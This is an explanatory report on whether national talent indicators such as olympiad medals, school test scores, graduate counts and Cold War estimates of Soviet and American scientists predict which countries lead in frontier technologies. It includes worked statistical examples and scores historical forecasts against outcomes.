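# Do national talent indicators predict which countries lead in frontier technologies?

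## What is a talent indicator, and when does it predict leadership?

A talent indicator is a national statistic about skilled people or their output that forecasters use as a stand-in for a country's ability to develop technology. Examples include medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the number of engineers a country graduates, the papers its scientists publish and the researchers who move there from abroad. These figures are useful to ministries, intelligence agencies and investment funds that have to judge today which country will lead in a frontier technology (one whose best current version only a few countries can produce) in ten or twenty years. There may be no products to compare yet, but many of the people who will build them are already in schools and laboratories, and governments count them.

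US intelligence agencies counted Soviet graduates for the CIA's *Capabilities and Trends of Soviet Science and Technology* (1956), and analysts still reason in much the same way about AI. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, calls talent "a quantifiable input" and describes the US-Chinese rivalry in AI models as "essentially a proxy competition for talent". According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, 46.4% of the leading AI researchers in the study's 2022 sample worked in the United States and 27.1% in China, but by 2025 China was ahead by 40.6% to 34.2%. The Hoover Institution's *The 2026 US Talent Report* (2026) warns that American advantages over China in scientific and technical talent are narrowing rapidly. These figures describe the present, and using them as a forecast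 assumes that the country with the people will later have the technology.

*Measuring Science, Technology, and Innovation*, a review for a panel of the US National Academies, defines an indicator as a set of facts that "tells us something meaningful about the underlying phenomenon of interest". The phenomenon here is a country's scientific and technological capacity, which *Can Science and Technology Capacity be Measured?* (2015) treats as a theoretical construct that nobody can observe directly. The paper compares countries using proxies for capacity: trained scientists and engineers, research institutions, public research funds, infrastructure and connections to science abroad. A forecast based on talent alone leaves out all but the first of these.

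### What the indicators count

There are four types of talent indicators. Competition and test results include olympiad medals and scores on school tests such as PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Graduate and workforce counts cover degrees and employed scientists and engineers. Publication counts cover papers, often weighted by citations. Migration figures cover students and scientists who arrive, leave or return.

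These statistics differ in how early they change. A 17-year-old medallist may be ten years away from independent research, whereas a senior engineer who moves to another country can start work the next month. Hollenback, Lambert and Linkov distinguish leading indicators, which change before the outcome, from lagging ones, which change after it, in *Indicators and Metrics of Emerging Country-Level STEM Innovation*. They suggest that conference papers may give an early sign, but that work may have matured a great deal by the time it appears in Web of Science, a selective database of publications. They also report that most countries cannot collect good data on the migration of scientists.

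Figures from the same family of indicators can measure either a stock or a flow. A stock is the number of trained people a country has at one time; Eurostat's *Human resources in science and technology (HRST) stock* (2021) gives the example of physics PhDs employed in a country on a given date. A flow is the number a country gains or loses over a period, usually a year, and Eurostat treats flows as the guide to future supply. Which figure to trust depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Suppose one country has a million engineers and adds 50,000 a year after retirements, while another has 600,000 and adds 100,000. The first is still ahead after five years, by 1.25 million to 1.1 million, but after ten it is behind, by 1.5 million to 1.6 million.

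Ranking countries by average score can also give a different order from ranking them by number of top scorers. Suppose a small country has 50,000 15-year-olds with an average test score of 530, and a large one has 4 million with an average of 490. If scores in both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100, about 4.5% of students in the small country score above 700, or about 2,200 people, compared with 1.8% in the large country, or more than 71,000. The average is therefore misleading if a technology depends on a few thousand exceptional researchers, though it may matter more if the technology depends on a whole workforce able to run and repair new machines. Hanushek and Woessmann (2012), in *Do better schools lead to more growth?*, found that the share of students with basic skills and the share of high performers were each separately related to economic growth, so neither measure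 can simply replace the other.

The number of people trained in a field also differs from the number working on the technology in question. The OECD's *The Measurement of Scientific and Technological Activities* (1995), the manual behind much of the official data, allows statisticians to count people by qualification or by occupation. The first method counts people who might do scientific or technical work, and the second counts those who are doing it. The results differ because some graduates retire, lose their jobs or go into management, and some working engineers never took the degree. Totals also depend heavily on who is included. According to the OECD, including technicians almost doubled the count for its member countries, and perhaps one in four people in the university-level group had a degree in natural science, mathematics or engineering. Even an exact count of engineers would not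 show how many work on a particular technology, such as reactors.

### Three kinds of leadership

Leadership can mean being first to demonstrate a technology, having the best-performing version, or dominating its production and use. In solar power, a different country has led in each sense. Bell Laboratories in the United States demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. In 2022 a German institute, Fraunhofer ISE, announced a record efficiency of 47.6% for a specialised cell that works under concentrated sunlight. By then Chinese factories were making most of the world's solar panels. A 1950 forecast that "the United States will lead in solar cells" would therefore have been right or wrong depending on which meaning of leadership was used.

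Much commentary assumes, without discussion, that leading in a technology means being first to develop it. Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, argues that assessments of China's rise focus overwhelmingly on the ability to generate novel advances and so neglect diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy after its introduction. The definition of leadership also affects which talent to count, because one strong laboratory may be enough to be first, but wide use takes large numbers of competent engineers and technicians.

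NNCTA's *Securing America’s Future*, a pilot assessment by a US research network, says that "leadership cannot be measured directly" and uses features of scientific papers as substitutes, but warns that these may become misleading policy goals. Its results depend on how papers are counted. China passed the United States in the most-cited 1% of papers in 2018, or in 2022 if papers with both American and Chinese authors are excluded. If American collaborations with allies are added, the United States still had more. Paper counts are also a poor measure of leadership here because publications are used to predict it, so a test would mostly compare a number with itself. Leadership has to be measured by something outside the talent statistics, such as a working reactor, a faster chip or a share of world production.

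### How to test a forecast from talent

A fair test identifies the country that ranked first on the indicator at a stated date, using only the figures forecasters had at the time. It then checks whether that country led after a lag, the time between the date of the indicator and the date of the outcome, using a definition of leadership fixed beforehand. Finally, it compares the indicator's accuracy with that of a baseline, a simple rival prediction such as that the leader at the indicator's date will stay ahead, or that the country with the largest economy or research budget will lead.

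Fixing the lag in advance matters because a forecaster who can choose it afterwards can make almost any indicator appear to predict correctly by waiting longer. The right lag is also hard to choose. The OECD notes that training takes a long time and that many of the statistics are "frequently some years out of date", so a forecast dated 1995 might rest on people counted in 1991. Hollenback and colleagues propose a check for one indicator that is roughly suitable and lacks only a baseline. They would take the countries of origin of people who applied to PhD programmes ten years ago and see whether those countries are now emerging in science and technology.

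Without a baseline for comparison, almost any headcount will seem to predict leadership, because large, rich countries have more graduates, papers and laboratories than small, poor ones and also produce more advanced technology. Hollenback and colleagues cite Bernard and Busse, who predicted Olympic medal counts accurately from national size, wealth and resources. Counting promising young swimmers to forecast medals would be worthwhile only if it gave better predictions than that, and the same is true of counting promising young physicists to forecast technological leadership.

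The simple baseline of betting on the present leader can also fail. Hanushek and Woessmann give an example from the 1960s, though its outcome is income rather than technology. Latin America then had more schooling than East Asia, Africa or the Middle East, which suggested that it would pull further ahead. It was also the richest of these regions, so the baseline would have favored it too. East Asia, the poorest of them, grew fastest between 1960 and 2000, at 4.5% a year.

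### Why a correlation at one date is not a prediction

In a single year's data, rich countries rank highest on both researchers per head and technological output. That correlation doesn't show whether the researchers produced the technology or the technology came first and paid for the researchers. *Unfolding the innovation system for the development of countries* (2017) provides some evidence that technology comes first. It followed countries' patents, papers and exports across broad fields, and found that a country's technological portfolio held more information about its future scientific fields than its science did about its future technology. The study covers which fields a country is active in, not whether it leads them, but it gives some reason to suspect that some talent statistics record a lead that a country already has.

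How well test scores predict economic growth can depend heavily on which years are compared. Hanushek and Woessmann compared the economic growth of 50 countries between 1960 and 2000 with average scores on tests held between 1964 and 2003, so some students took their tests after the growth had happened. In *America's Economic Future Does Not Hinge on PISA Scores*, Komatsu and Rappleye (2017) repeated the analysis with growth from 1995 to 2014, because students take decades to become a large part of the workforce. Test scores explained 57% of the variation in growth between countries in the original analysis, but only 11% in the new one.

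An earlier timing check by Hanushek and Woessmann found the opposite. Using only tests from before 1985 and growth from 1980 to 2000, they found that a difference of one standard deviation in scores went with 3.8 percentage points more growth a year, against 3.0 points for the same years with all the tests included. Both checks have weaknesses. The tests and the growth in Komatsu and Rappleye's version still overlap by several years, and the earlier check had data for only 25 countries. A strong correlation within one period therefore doesn't seem to show whether the relation would hold if the indicator were measured before the outcome.

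### A worked example, and the problem of small numbers

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two rankings agree. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. With n countries, and d the difference between a country's two ranks, the formula (if there are no ties) is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here are five invented countries, ranked on a talent indicator, on leadership at the same date, and on leadership fifteen years later.

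| Country | Talent indicator | Leadership at the time | Leadership 15 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The indicator places four countries one rank away from their later positions and C in the correct position, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. It puts A first when B leads, though most people would call 0.8 a strong result. The baseline that nothing changes misplaces only D and E, which gives Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and it correctly puts B first. A forecaster who reported only the 0.8 would hide that the indicator gave the wrong leader and that the baseline did better.

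A high rank correlation can hide a wrong forecast of the leader, and including more countries can make this problem worse. If an indicator ranks fifty countries perfectly except that it swaps the top two, Spearman's ρ is 0.9999, but the forecast of the leader is still wrong. Most of that agreement comes from countries that were never in contention. An evaluation therefore needs both a score for the whole ranking and a statement of whether the top country was right.

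With few countries, the results depend a good deal on luck. Five countries can finish in 120 different orders, and 8 of those give a ρ of 0.8 or more, so an indicator with no predictive value would do that well about one time in fifteen. It would pick the right leader one time in five. The gap between 0.8 and 0.9 in the example comes from a single swap of neighbours, which is far too little to show that the baseline is the better method in general. There are also many indicators to try. If someone tested twenty independent, worthless ones, the chance that at least one would reach 0.8 is about three in four.

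Hanushek and Woessmann, who use data from 50 countries, admit that the limited observations make it "virtually impossible to identify causality in a thoroughly convincing manner". A frontier technology may have three or four serious contenders. Pooling several technologies helps only to a limited extent, because the contenders are often the same few states, with the same wars and budgets, so ten technologies led by one country amount to far fewer than ten independent trials. A correlation alone cannot settle whether talent indicators predict leadership. Most of the evidence has to come from individual cases, with the dates recorded, and from whether skilled people made the difference in each case.

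## Do olympiad medals and school test scores point to the leading countries?

Olympiads and school tests are the earliest talent indicators because they assess people before they have a degree, a job or a publication. The best evidence on what happens to those people later comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school pupils under 20. Each country picks up to six contestants, usually through its own competitions. They work individually on six hard problems worth seven points each, and slightly fewer than half win a gold, silver or bronze medal.

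### What became of the contestants

In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000, using a register of mathematics doctorates and a database of mathematical papers. They counted each contestant's publications and citations up to 2015, then estimated how later careers varied with Olympiad score, allowing for the contestant's country and year.

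The average score was 16 out of 42. Each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more papers and 4.3% more citations. Someone who scored ten points more than a teammate was thus about ten percentage points more likely to earn the doctorate, a large difference given that 22% of all contestants earned one. Points on the hardest problems were stronger predictors than points on the easy ones. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten leading departments.

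Contestants from low-income countries published 34% fewer mathematical papers and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from high-income countries with equal scores, and they were 16 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics. On average, the contestants from low-income countries had scored slightly higher. Agarwal and Gaule also searched online for the medallists' current jobs and found no sign that those from poorer countries had moved in greater numbers into other academic fields or visible posts in industry. They could not establish the cause. Plausible reasons are weak universities, better-paid careers outside science, and heavier training for the contest, which would make a score overstate ability.

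The pattern is similar for prizes beyond mathematics. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2025), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, report that medallists from the international science olympiads, about 1,000 students a year, go on to win 10% of the world's most prestigious science prizes. About 3% of IMO gold medallists win one. The exact figures are less certain than the pattern, because their 2024 draft put the medallists' share at 5% and the rate for IMO gold medallists at about 1.8%. That draft covered 126 prizes and the 2,125 people who won them between 2010 and 2023.

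The draft also shows that the link between olympiad success and later prizes varies by subject. IMO contestants had won 82% of the prizes that went to olympiad participants. Physics medallists were only about twice as likely to win a prize as graduates of ten leading universities, and chemistry and biology medallists were no more likely than those graduates. This makes olympiad results less useful for predicting leadership in reactors or rockets, which draw more on physics and chemistry than on number theory. Even on the higher figure, nine in ten prizes go to people who never won an olympiad medal, partly because the contests were small when many of today's prizewinners were at school.

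So a medal is good evidence about a person, but only about their research in mathematics and science. These studies also credit contestants with their papers and prizes wherever they did the work.

### The team table as a forecast

Countries are ranked unofficially by their contestants' total scores, and newspapers have long treated the ranking as a contest between states. When the American and Soviet teams tied on 203 points in 1986, the Los Angeles Times (1986) ran the story as *'Math Wars'*. If medals predict national leadership, the countries at the top of the ranking in the 1970s and 1980s should have led in advanced technology about twenty years later, when their contestants were around 37.

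The table below covers the 19 contests from 1970 to 1989 (there was none in 1980). The author compiled the counts, which include ties, from the yearly results, including IMO tables and the unofficial compilation *imo scores*. The brief judgements about industry are also the author's.

| Country | First places, 1970–79 | First places, 1981–89 | Top-three finishes | Computing, 1990–2009 | Aerospace, 1990–2009 |
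|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USSR (later Russia) | 5 | 3 | 14 | Minor producer | Joint leader in crewed spaceflight, weak in airliners |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 10 | Leader in processors and software | Largest industry |
| Hungary | 3 | 0 | 9 | Minor producer | Minor producer |
| Romania | 1 | 2 | 7 | Minor producer | Minor producer |
| East Germany | 0 | 0 | 6 | Ceased to exist in 1990 | Ceased to exist in 1990 |
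| West Germany (later Germany) | 0 | 2 | 6 | Strong in business software | Partner in Airbus |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 4 | Strong in processor design | Airbus partner, leading engine maker |
| China | 0 | 1 | 2 | Large assembler | First crewed flight in 2003 |

Hungary and Romania together won six contests and led in neither industry. The table also omits several countries that led in other fields or periods. Japanese firms dominated memory chips in the 1980s, South Korean firms overtook them in the 1990s, and Taiwan came to lead in making chips to other companies' designs. *imo scores* first lists South Korea in 1988 (in 22nd place), Japan in 1990 and Taiwan in 1992. France, the home of Airbus and the Ariane rocket, placed 14th in 1977 and 15th in 1982.

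The olympiad ranking can be tested as a forecast that the winning country will lead in computing twenty years later. American firms led in processors and software throughout 1990–2009, so the forecast would have been right for three of 19 contests, those of 1977, 1981 and 1986. Predicting that the current leader would stay ahead would have been right every time. The United States first entered in 1974, but leaving out the four earlier contests still gives only three correct forecasts out of 15. In aerospace, the forecast would have been right three times out of 19 if the leader is the country with the largest industry, and ten times if Russia counts as a joint leader for its crewed spacecraft. These scores were calculated for this report, and they amount to far fewer than 19 separate tests because the outcome hardly changed over the two decades.

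Countries with equal olympiad results can later differ in technological strength. Hungary and the United States tied at the 1984 IMO, each with 195 points, one gold medal, four silvers and a bronze, according to the official table. By 2004, the United States was clearly ahead in technology.

China is the best example for the view that olympiad medals predict technological leadership. It first took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad in 1985, and it finished first, alone or jointly, in 15 of the 20 contests from 1989 to 2009 that *imo scores* lists. Its later rise in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail fits that record, and commentators now cite its medals in forecasts about AI. But Iran won in 1998 and Bulgaria in 2003, and neither became a technological leader. China's growing economy and research budget would also have pointed to its rise, so it is hard to tell whether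 the medals improved the prediction.

### Why a link between people can vanish between countries

Scores predict careers well but national leadership badly. These findings are compatible because Agarwal and Gaule's estimate for each extra point controls for the contestant's country. It implies that a Romanian with 35 points will probably outdo a Romanian with 20, but it can't be used to predict whether Romania will outdo Japan.

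One reason is that every country sends six people, whatever its size, so the ranking doesn't show how many others each could have sent. If mathematical ability follows the same bell curve everywhere, the sixth-best of one million teenagers would be about 4.4 standard deviations above the average, and the sixth-best of 20 million about 5.0. The larger country would have twenty times as many people above any given level, but the weakest member of its team would be only 0.6 of a standard deviation better, and good coaching might close that gap.

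With so few contestants, the rankings are also unstable. Romania placed 15th in 1977 and first in 1978, while Hungary fell from sixth in 1987 to 16th a year later. A team's rank can also reflect its size rather than its ability. In 1981 the Soviet team came ninth, with 230 points in the IMO's *Team Score Distribution*, because it brought six contestants when the leading teams had eight. It averaged 38.3 points per contestant, more than the United Kingdom, which came third with 301 points from eight contestants, according to IMO figures.

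The early rankings also covered few countries, and at first only Eastern European ones. IMO's *Results* list 14 countries in 1970, 50 in 1989 and 110 in 2025. The absence of the United States before 1974 was not evidence of weak American mathematics, since the country came second in its first year, 13 points behind the Soviet Union, in the table that accompanies Monk (1974), *International Mathematical Olympiad 1974*.

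States decide whom to send to the IMO and how hard to prepare them. Tanya Khovanova, who competed for the Soviet Union, describes in *The First Western IMO* (2010) how local officials delayed the travel documents of Jewish students who had qualified for the final training camp, which kept some of them off the team. The Soviet score therefore did not always reflect the country's best six students. Coaching can also raise a score. In a randomised trial of advanced olympiad training, Gaule and colleagues found that students offered the course did better afterwards on the IMO's combinatorics problems, which involve counting and arrangement. A country can climb the ranking by training a few dozen teenagers well, without having more scientists or better laboratories.

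After the contest, medallists have different opportunities, as the 34% gap in papers illustrates, and some emigrate, which can move their whole career to a rival country. In an invented example of how these factors combine, country A is small and coaches its team intensively, while country B is large and rich.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Team score (maximum 252) | 216 | 192 |
| Teenagers of about team standard | 600 | 6,000 |
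| Share who go into research | 10% | 20% |
| Researchers produced | 60 | 1,200 |
| Researchers who move to the other country | 30 | 0 |
| Researchers finally at work there | 30 | 1,230 |

Now suppose that in both countries the stronger half of these teenagers are twice as likely to become researchers as the weaker half. In A, 40 of the stronger 300 and 20 of the weaker 300 become researchers. In B, 800 of the stronger 3,000 and 400 of the weaker 3,000 do. Ability predicts careers equally well in both countries, and a university choosing between two applicants would be right to look at their scores. Yet A wins the olympiad by 24 points and ends up with one researcher for every 41 in B. Olympiad results could still be useful for comparing countries, since a country with 6,000 such teenagers and good universities may also win. But the ranking has to be tested on countries directly, and it did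 badly on that test.

### The 1964 mathematics study

Tests of ordinary pupils avoid some of these problems. They sample thousands of students rather than a team of six, so one good coach cannot change the result, and they measure the wider population that will staff factories and design offices. The earliest large test is also old enough to compare its results with how countries did in the following decades.

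The First International Mathematics Study tested pupils in 12 countries in 1964. American 13-year-olds came 11th, and American students taking mathematics in their last year of school came last. The older Americans ranked last partly because they were a less selective group. About seven in ten American teenagers stayed to the end of secondary school, compared with roughly one in ten in England and West Germany. Enrolment doesn't explain the 13-year-olds' result, because nearly all children that age were in school in every country tested.

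The 13-year-olds tested in 1964 were 18 when Americans landed on the Moon in 1969, and older people built the rockets. The landing is therefore not evidence against these scores, though people often cite it. The fair comparison is with the period from the mid-1970s onward, when that generation was at work and American firms led in microprocessors, personal computers and software. Steve Wozniak, who designed the first Apple computers, was born in 1950 and belonged to almost exactly the age group that had come 11th.

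The study's scores correctly pointed to Japan as a rising industrial power. Japanese 13-year-olds scored near the top, and by the mid-1980s Japan's companies were outselling American ones in memory chips. But using the scores to predict the leader in computing would have put the United States almost last, whereas the simple baseline would have put it first. The scores also couldn't be used to assess the Soviet Union, the main technological rival of the day, because it did not take part.

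Poor test results nevertheless continued to prompt gloomy forecasts. In *A Nation at Risk* (1983), a US government commission warned that foreign competitors were overtaking the country in industry, science and innovation, based partly on American pupils' weak results in international tests. The warning looked reasonable for steel, cars and memory chips, but over the next twenty years American companies took the lead in internet services and kept it in software and processors. School reform might explain some of this, but most of the people who built those industries had left school before any reform could affect them.

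### Test scores and economic growth

The most influential argument for taking school tests seriously is that higher scores are linked to faster economic growth. Hanushek and Woessmann, whose work on 50 countries came up earlier, estimate that income per head has grown about two percentage points a year faster in countries whose scores are one standard deviation higher, after allowing for income in 1960 and years of schooling. Over forty years, that difference would make a country more than twice as rich as it would otherwise have been, so test scores would matter a great deal even if the true effect were half as large.

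A second problem, besides the one of timing that Komatsu and Rappleye raised, is that growth may improve schools rather than better schools causing growth. Hanushek and Woessmann reply that countries that spend more on schools do not reliably get better scores, so getting richer should not by itself raise scores. This is a fair point about spending, but rising incomes could also raise scores by making children healthier and parents more ambitious. A third problem is that the countries fall into regional groups. East Asia had high scores and fast growth while Latin America had low scores and slow growth, but the two regions also differed in trade policy, inflation and much else. Hanushek and Woessmann find that the relation between scores and growth weakens but survives when East Asia is excluded, which suggests that East Asia alone does not explain it.

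Even if the objections all failed, growth would still be different from frontier leadership. Poor countries can grow quickly by adopting existing machines and methods from elsewhere, and a workforce with solid basic skills probably helps them do it. A country that starts with an income of $5,000 per person and grows at 6% a year reaches about $16,000 after twenty years, while one that starts at $30,000 and grows at 2% reaches about $45,000. The slower-growing country is still far richer and better placed to pay for expensive research.

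Growth per head also doesn't measure a country's size or how concentrated its resources are, and a frontier programme may need only a few laboratories with a very large budget. The Soviet economy grew slowly in the 1970s and 1980s, and even a perfect forecast of that growth would not have indicated that the country would launch Mir, the most advanced space station of its time, in 1986.

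## Did counting scientists and engineers show who would lead?

Graduates and working engineers are closer to new technology than schoolchildren are, so counts of them should predict leadership better than olympiads or school tests do. The best-documented trial of this idea was in the 1950s, when American officials compared the numbers of scientists and engineers in the United States and the Soviet Union and based forecasts on the comparison.

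### The "two to three times" claim

Nicholas DeWitt, a Soviet émigré at Harvard's Russian Research Center, published the most influential count in 1955. As Time summarised it, the Soviet graduating class of 1954 was 40% smaller than the American one but had twice as many engineers, 80% more agricultural specialists and three times as many physicians. The total supply of trained scientists and engineers was about equal in the two countries. Officials at the CIA, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission reduced this to the claim that the Soviet Union was graduating two to three times as many scientists and engineers a year as the United States.

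DeWitt's own tables did not support that claim. *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (Kaiser, 2012) shows that the ratio holds only for engineering, agriculture and health combined. Counting engineering, science and mathematics instead cuts the Soviet advantage by a factor of ten. The United States was producing twice as many physics graduates as the Soviet Union.

Part-time students also inflated the Soviet figures. Most of them had full-time jobs and studied by correspondence, and one instructor might mark the work of 80 of them, even in organic chemistry. In a lecture at MIT, Kaiser (2020) compares the number of American and Soviet students with and without part-timers. Counting everyone, there were about 400 American students for every 300 Soviet ones. Roughly a quarter of the Americans and three-quarters of the Soviets studied technical subjects, which makes 100 Americans to 225 Soviets.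 Counting only full-time students, there were 300 Americans for every 100 Soviets. If the same shares apply, the Soviet lead disappears, with 75 technical students on each side.

Kaiser concludes that the United States and the Soviet Union were almost level in engineering, science and mathematics combined, but this may overstate how close they were. The CIA estimated in 1956 that only slightly more than half as many Americans as Soviets were graduating in engineering and the physical sciences. The Soviet Union probably trained more new engineers, but it was a mistake to present this as a lead across all of science.

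The quality of the training was also hard to compare. In the CIA's *Scientific Manpower Resources of the USSR* (1956), a speech to the Council on Foreign Relations, an agency official praised the Bauman school in Moscow, where mechanical engineering students spent 89% of their class time on technical subjects, compared with 78% in a similar course at MIT. But the official also said Soviet courses were narrow and rewarded memory more than understanding. A metallurgy student, for example, studied only one of eleven branches of non-ferrous metallurgy.

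### How the count helped to pass a law

According to Time, the physicist Edward Teller, often called the father of the hydrogen bomb, wrote in *Air Force* magazine in April 1957 that the world's best scientists had undoubtedly been in the United States ten years earlier, and predicted that they would be in Russia in another ten. He told Time (1957) that today's science was "the technology of tomorrow", so a country that led in science education and basic research could win without a war.

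That November, after the launch of Sputnik, a presidential committee similarly warned that the Soviet Union would be ahead in most scientific fields in five or ten years unless the United States developed more scientists, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Education Aid Proposed*. In the same newsletter, the director of MIT's Center for International Studies attributed the Soviet satellites mainly to the state's power to assign its best people and resources to a few projects, rather than to large numbers of graduates.

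Physicists nevertheless used the headcount to argue for more money. Hans Bethe, a former president of the American Physical Society, repeated the "two to three times" ratio on the radio, although Kaiser found pencilled queries on Bethe's script about where the number came from. Isidor Rabi, a Nobel laureate who knew President Eisenhower personally, urged him to use Sputnik as a reason to train more scientists. According to Kaiser, notes of their meeting suggest that Rabi or some of his colleagues doubted that any gap existed.

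Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act in September 1958. It provided about $1 billion and was the first major federal aid to education since the land-grant college act of 1862. Sputnik and the Soviet count helped the act pass Congress, but they were not its only causes. Johanningmeier (2012), in *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration*, notes that the administration had been studying the supply of scientists since 1953, partly because low birth rates in the 1930s meant fewer young workers.

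The Act paid for 7,000 graduate fellowships in four years, or about 1,750 a year, when American universities were awarding only 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences. Yet a former Air Force personnel planner admitted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Real Is Our Shortage of Scientific Manpower?* (1958) that nobody knew how many scientists the country needed. Some firms were laying engineers off, while others hired more than they needed in order to win government contracts. By 1971, 1,053 physicists were competing for 53 jobs through the American Institute of Physics' placement service. Kaiser cites a National Research Council panel which concluded that, after decades of trying, economists had never accurately forecast supply and demand for scientists even within the United States.

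### One estimate, opposite rankings

The most careful comparison of the period was the CIA's October 1956 National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet science and technology (NIE 11-6-56), a formal assessment agreed by the US intelligence agencies. It gave several counts of scientists and engineers, all for mid-1956, and which country led depended on the count used.

| People counted | USSR | United States | Soviet number as a share of the American |
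|---|---|---|---|
| All living graduates | 3,125,000 | 6,400,000 | 49% |
| Living graduates in scientific and technical subjects | 1,690,000 | 1,970,000 | 86% |
| Graduates employed in scientific and technical jobs | 1,360,000 | 1,240,000 | 110% |
| Those employed in physical sciences and engineering | 765,000 | 590,000 | 130% |
| Holders of higher degrees in physical sciences and engineering | 41,000 | 35,000 | 117% |
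| Scientists in research and teaching | 190,000 | 280,000 | 68% |
| Those researching or teaching physical sciences and engineering | 90,000 | 225,000 | 40% |

The Soviet Union had fewer technical graduates than the United States but more of them in technical jobs, because Soviet citizens had less freedom to change profession. Most of these people did inspection, maintenance and similar work, some of which Americans without degrees would have done. Fewer than 15% were in research or teaching. After subtracting the time scientists spent on teaching and administration, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had the equivalent of 125,000 full-time researchers, about half the American research effort.

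The agencies believed their figures were correct to within 10%. Errors of that size in both countries' figures could have reversed the Soviet lead in technical jobs, since the Soviet figure might have been as low as 1,224,000 and the American one as high as 1,364,000. The American lead in research and teaching would have held, because the highest Soviet figure (209,000) was well below the lowest American one (252,000). The Soviet lead among people employed in the physical sciences and engineering would also have held, but narrowly, with a lowest Soviet figure of 688,500 and a highest American one of 649,000.

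Even the research figures did not show which country would develop better weapons. The agencies noted that much American research went into consumer goods, while Soviet research concentrated on heavy industry and the military. They said no existing study allowed an accurate comparison of the two military efforts. In an appendix, they warned that personnel statistics were "not by themselves accurate measures" of national scientific and technological strength. Strength also depended on how well a country used its scientists, how many technicians supported them and how developed its economy was, and the agencies did not think these factors could be put into numbers.

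### How the estimate's forecasts turned out

The agencies expected the Soviet Union to have about as many scientists, engineers and technicians as the United States by 1961. There is no reliable count of technicians for both countries, but the forecast was right about graduates and may have understated the Soviet number. In its March 1956 speech, the CIA projected that the Soviet Union would graduate 90,000 people in engineering and the physical sciences in 1960, against 65,000 in the United States. The American figure was almost exact, while Soviet statistics for 1960 show more than 100,000 new engineers alone. By the early 1970s, comparisons by the US National Science Foundation put the Soviet Union ahead in research scientists and engineers too. If headcounts determined leadership, the Soviet Union should have been the leading technological power by the 1980s.

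The agencies were more specific about physics, forecasting that within a decade the Soviet Union would equal the United States in the scope, size and quality of its research and have more active physicists. The prediction about the number of physicists was probably wrong. Kaiser reports that the combined number of physicists and mathematicians grew at nearly the same rate in both countries for a quarter of a century, so a country that started behind would have stayed behind. The prediction about quality came closer. Between 1957 and 1966, six Soviet physicists won Nobel Prizes, compared with nine Americans, or eleven counting Yang and Lee, Chinese citizens working in the United States.

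Soviet physics was weaker in experiment than in theory. According to the estimate, the Soviet Union was about to finish the world's most powerful particle accelerator, and it did so in 1957. But Time's *The Brahmins of Redland* reported that the machine had not lived up to expectations. Physicists at Berkeley had already used a smaller one to discover the antiproton in 1955. Decades later, physics was still the Soviet Union's strongest science, according to Pendlebury's *Physics Stands Out As Foremost Field In Soviet Science*, but Soviet scientists complained that they lacked laboratory equipment and computers.

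The agencies were most confident about farming. They wrote that Soviet agricultural science would "almost certainly be improved", partly because Trofim Lysenko, who had rejected genetics with Stalin's backing, had just lost his main post. But Lysenko won the support of Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, and kept much of his influence until Khrushchev fell in 1964. The Soviet Union began buying large amounts of Western grain in 1963. Genetics recovered later, so the forecast eventually came true, but the agencies had set no date, and anyone who planned around it in 1956 would have been wrong for most of a decade.

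The agencies' best forecast was that the Soviet bloc would make fewer technological breakthroughs than the West, because the West had more first-rank scientists and more resources. Nobel Prizes in the sciences are an imperfect measure of this, since they reward discoveries more than inventions, but the gap is very large. From 1957 to 1986, about 90 Americans won one, compared with seven Soviet scientists, all physicists. Judging the top scientists and the support they received therefore predicted the outcome better than counting technical graduates did. It did no better than the simple baseline, though, because the United States already led in 1956.

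Several weaknesses in the Soviet system help explain why more graduates did not produce more discoveries. An article from the American mechanical engineers' society (ASME, 1955) reported chronic shortages of skilled people in high-priority areas, despite the large number of engineers in training. The intelligence agencies also found a shortage of technicians and mechanics, which left engineers doing simpler work. In a later Time article, the vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences complained that the best scientists avoided universities because heavy teaching left no time for research. Research institutes did not want to teach, so many students never learned from the country's best researchers.

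### Scoring Teller's forecast

Testing Teller's forecast requires a measure of where the best scientists were in 1967. Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine are a reasonable choice, and Teller's contemporaries used them too. In late 1957 Time counted 30 American prizes since 1930 and only two Russian ones since the awards began. Because the prizes often come ten or twenty years after the work, the fairest period to count is 1967 to 1986. About 70 Americans won in those years. The only Soviet winner was Pyotr Kapitsa, in 1978, for work done mostly in the 1930s.

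Soviet secrecy and isolation may have kept some scientists from winning a Nobel Prize, so the Fields Medal is a useful second measure. It goes to mathematicians under about 40, which shortens the delay between the work and the award, and mathematics was a Soviet strength that needed little equipment. From 1966 to 1978, six American and two Soviet mathematicians won it. This gap is much smaller than the one in Nobel Prizes, but it still contradicts the forecast.

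Teller's warning is unlikely to have kept the United States ahead by prompting the National Defense Education Act. Students who took up the first fellowships in 1959 would have finished their doctorates in about 1964 or 1965, so by 1967 they were only starting their careers. The extra research money that followed Sputnik could have helped established scientists sooner, but they were already the stronger group. The presidential committee's warning is harder to score because it was conditional on the United States failing to train more scientists.

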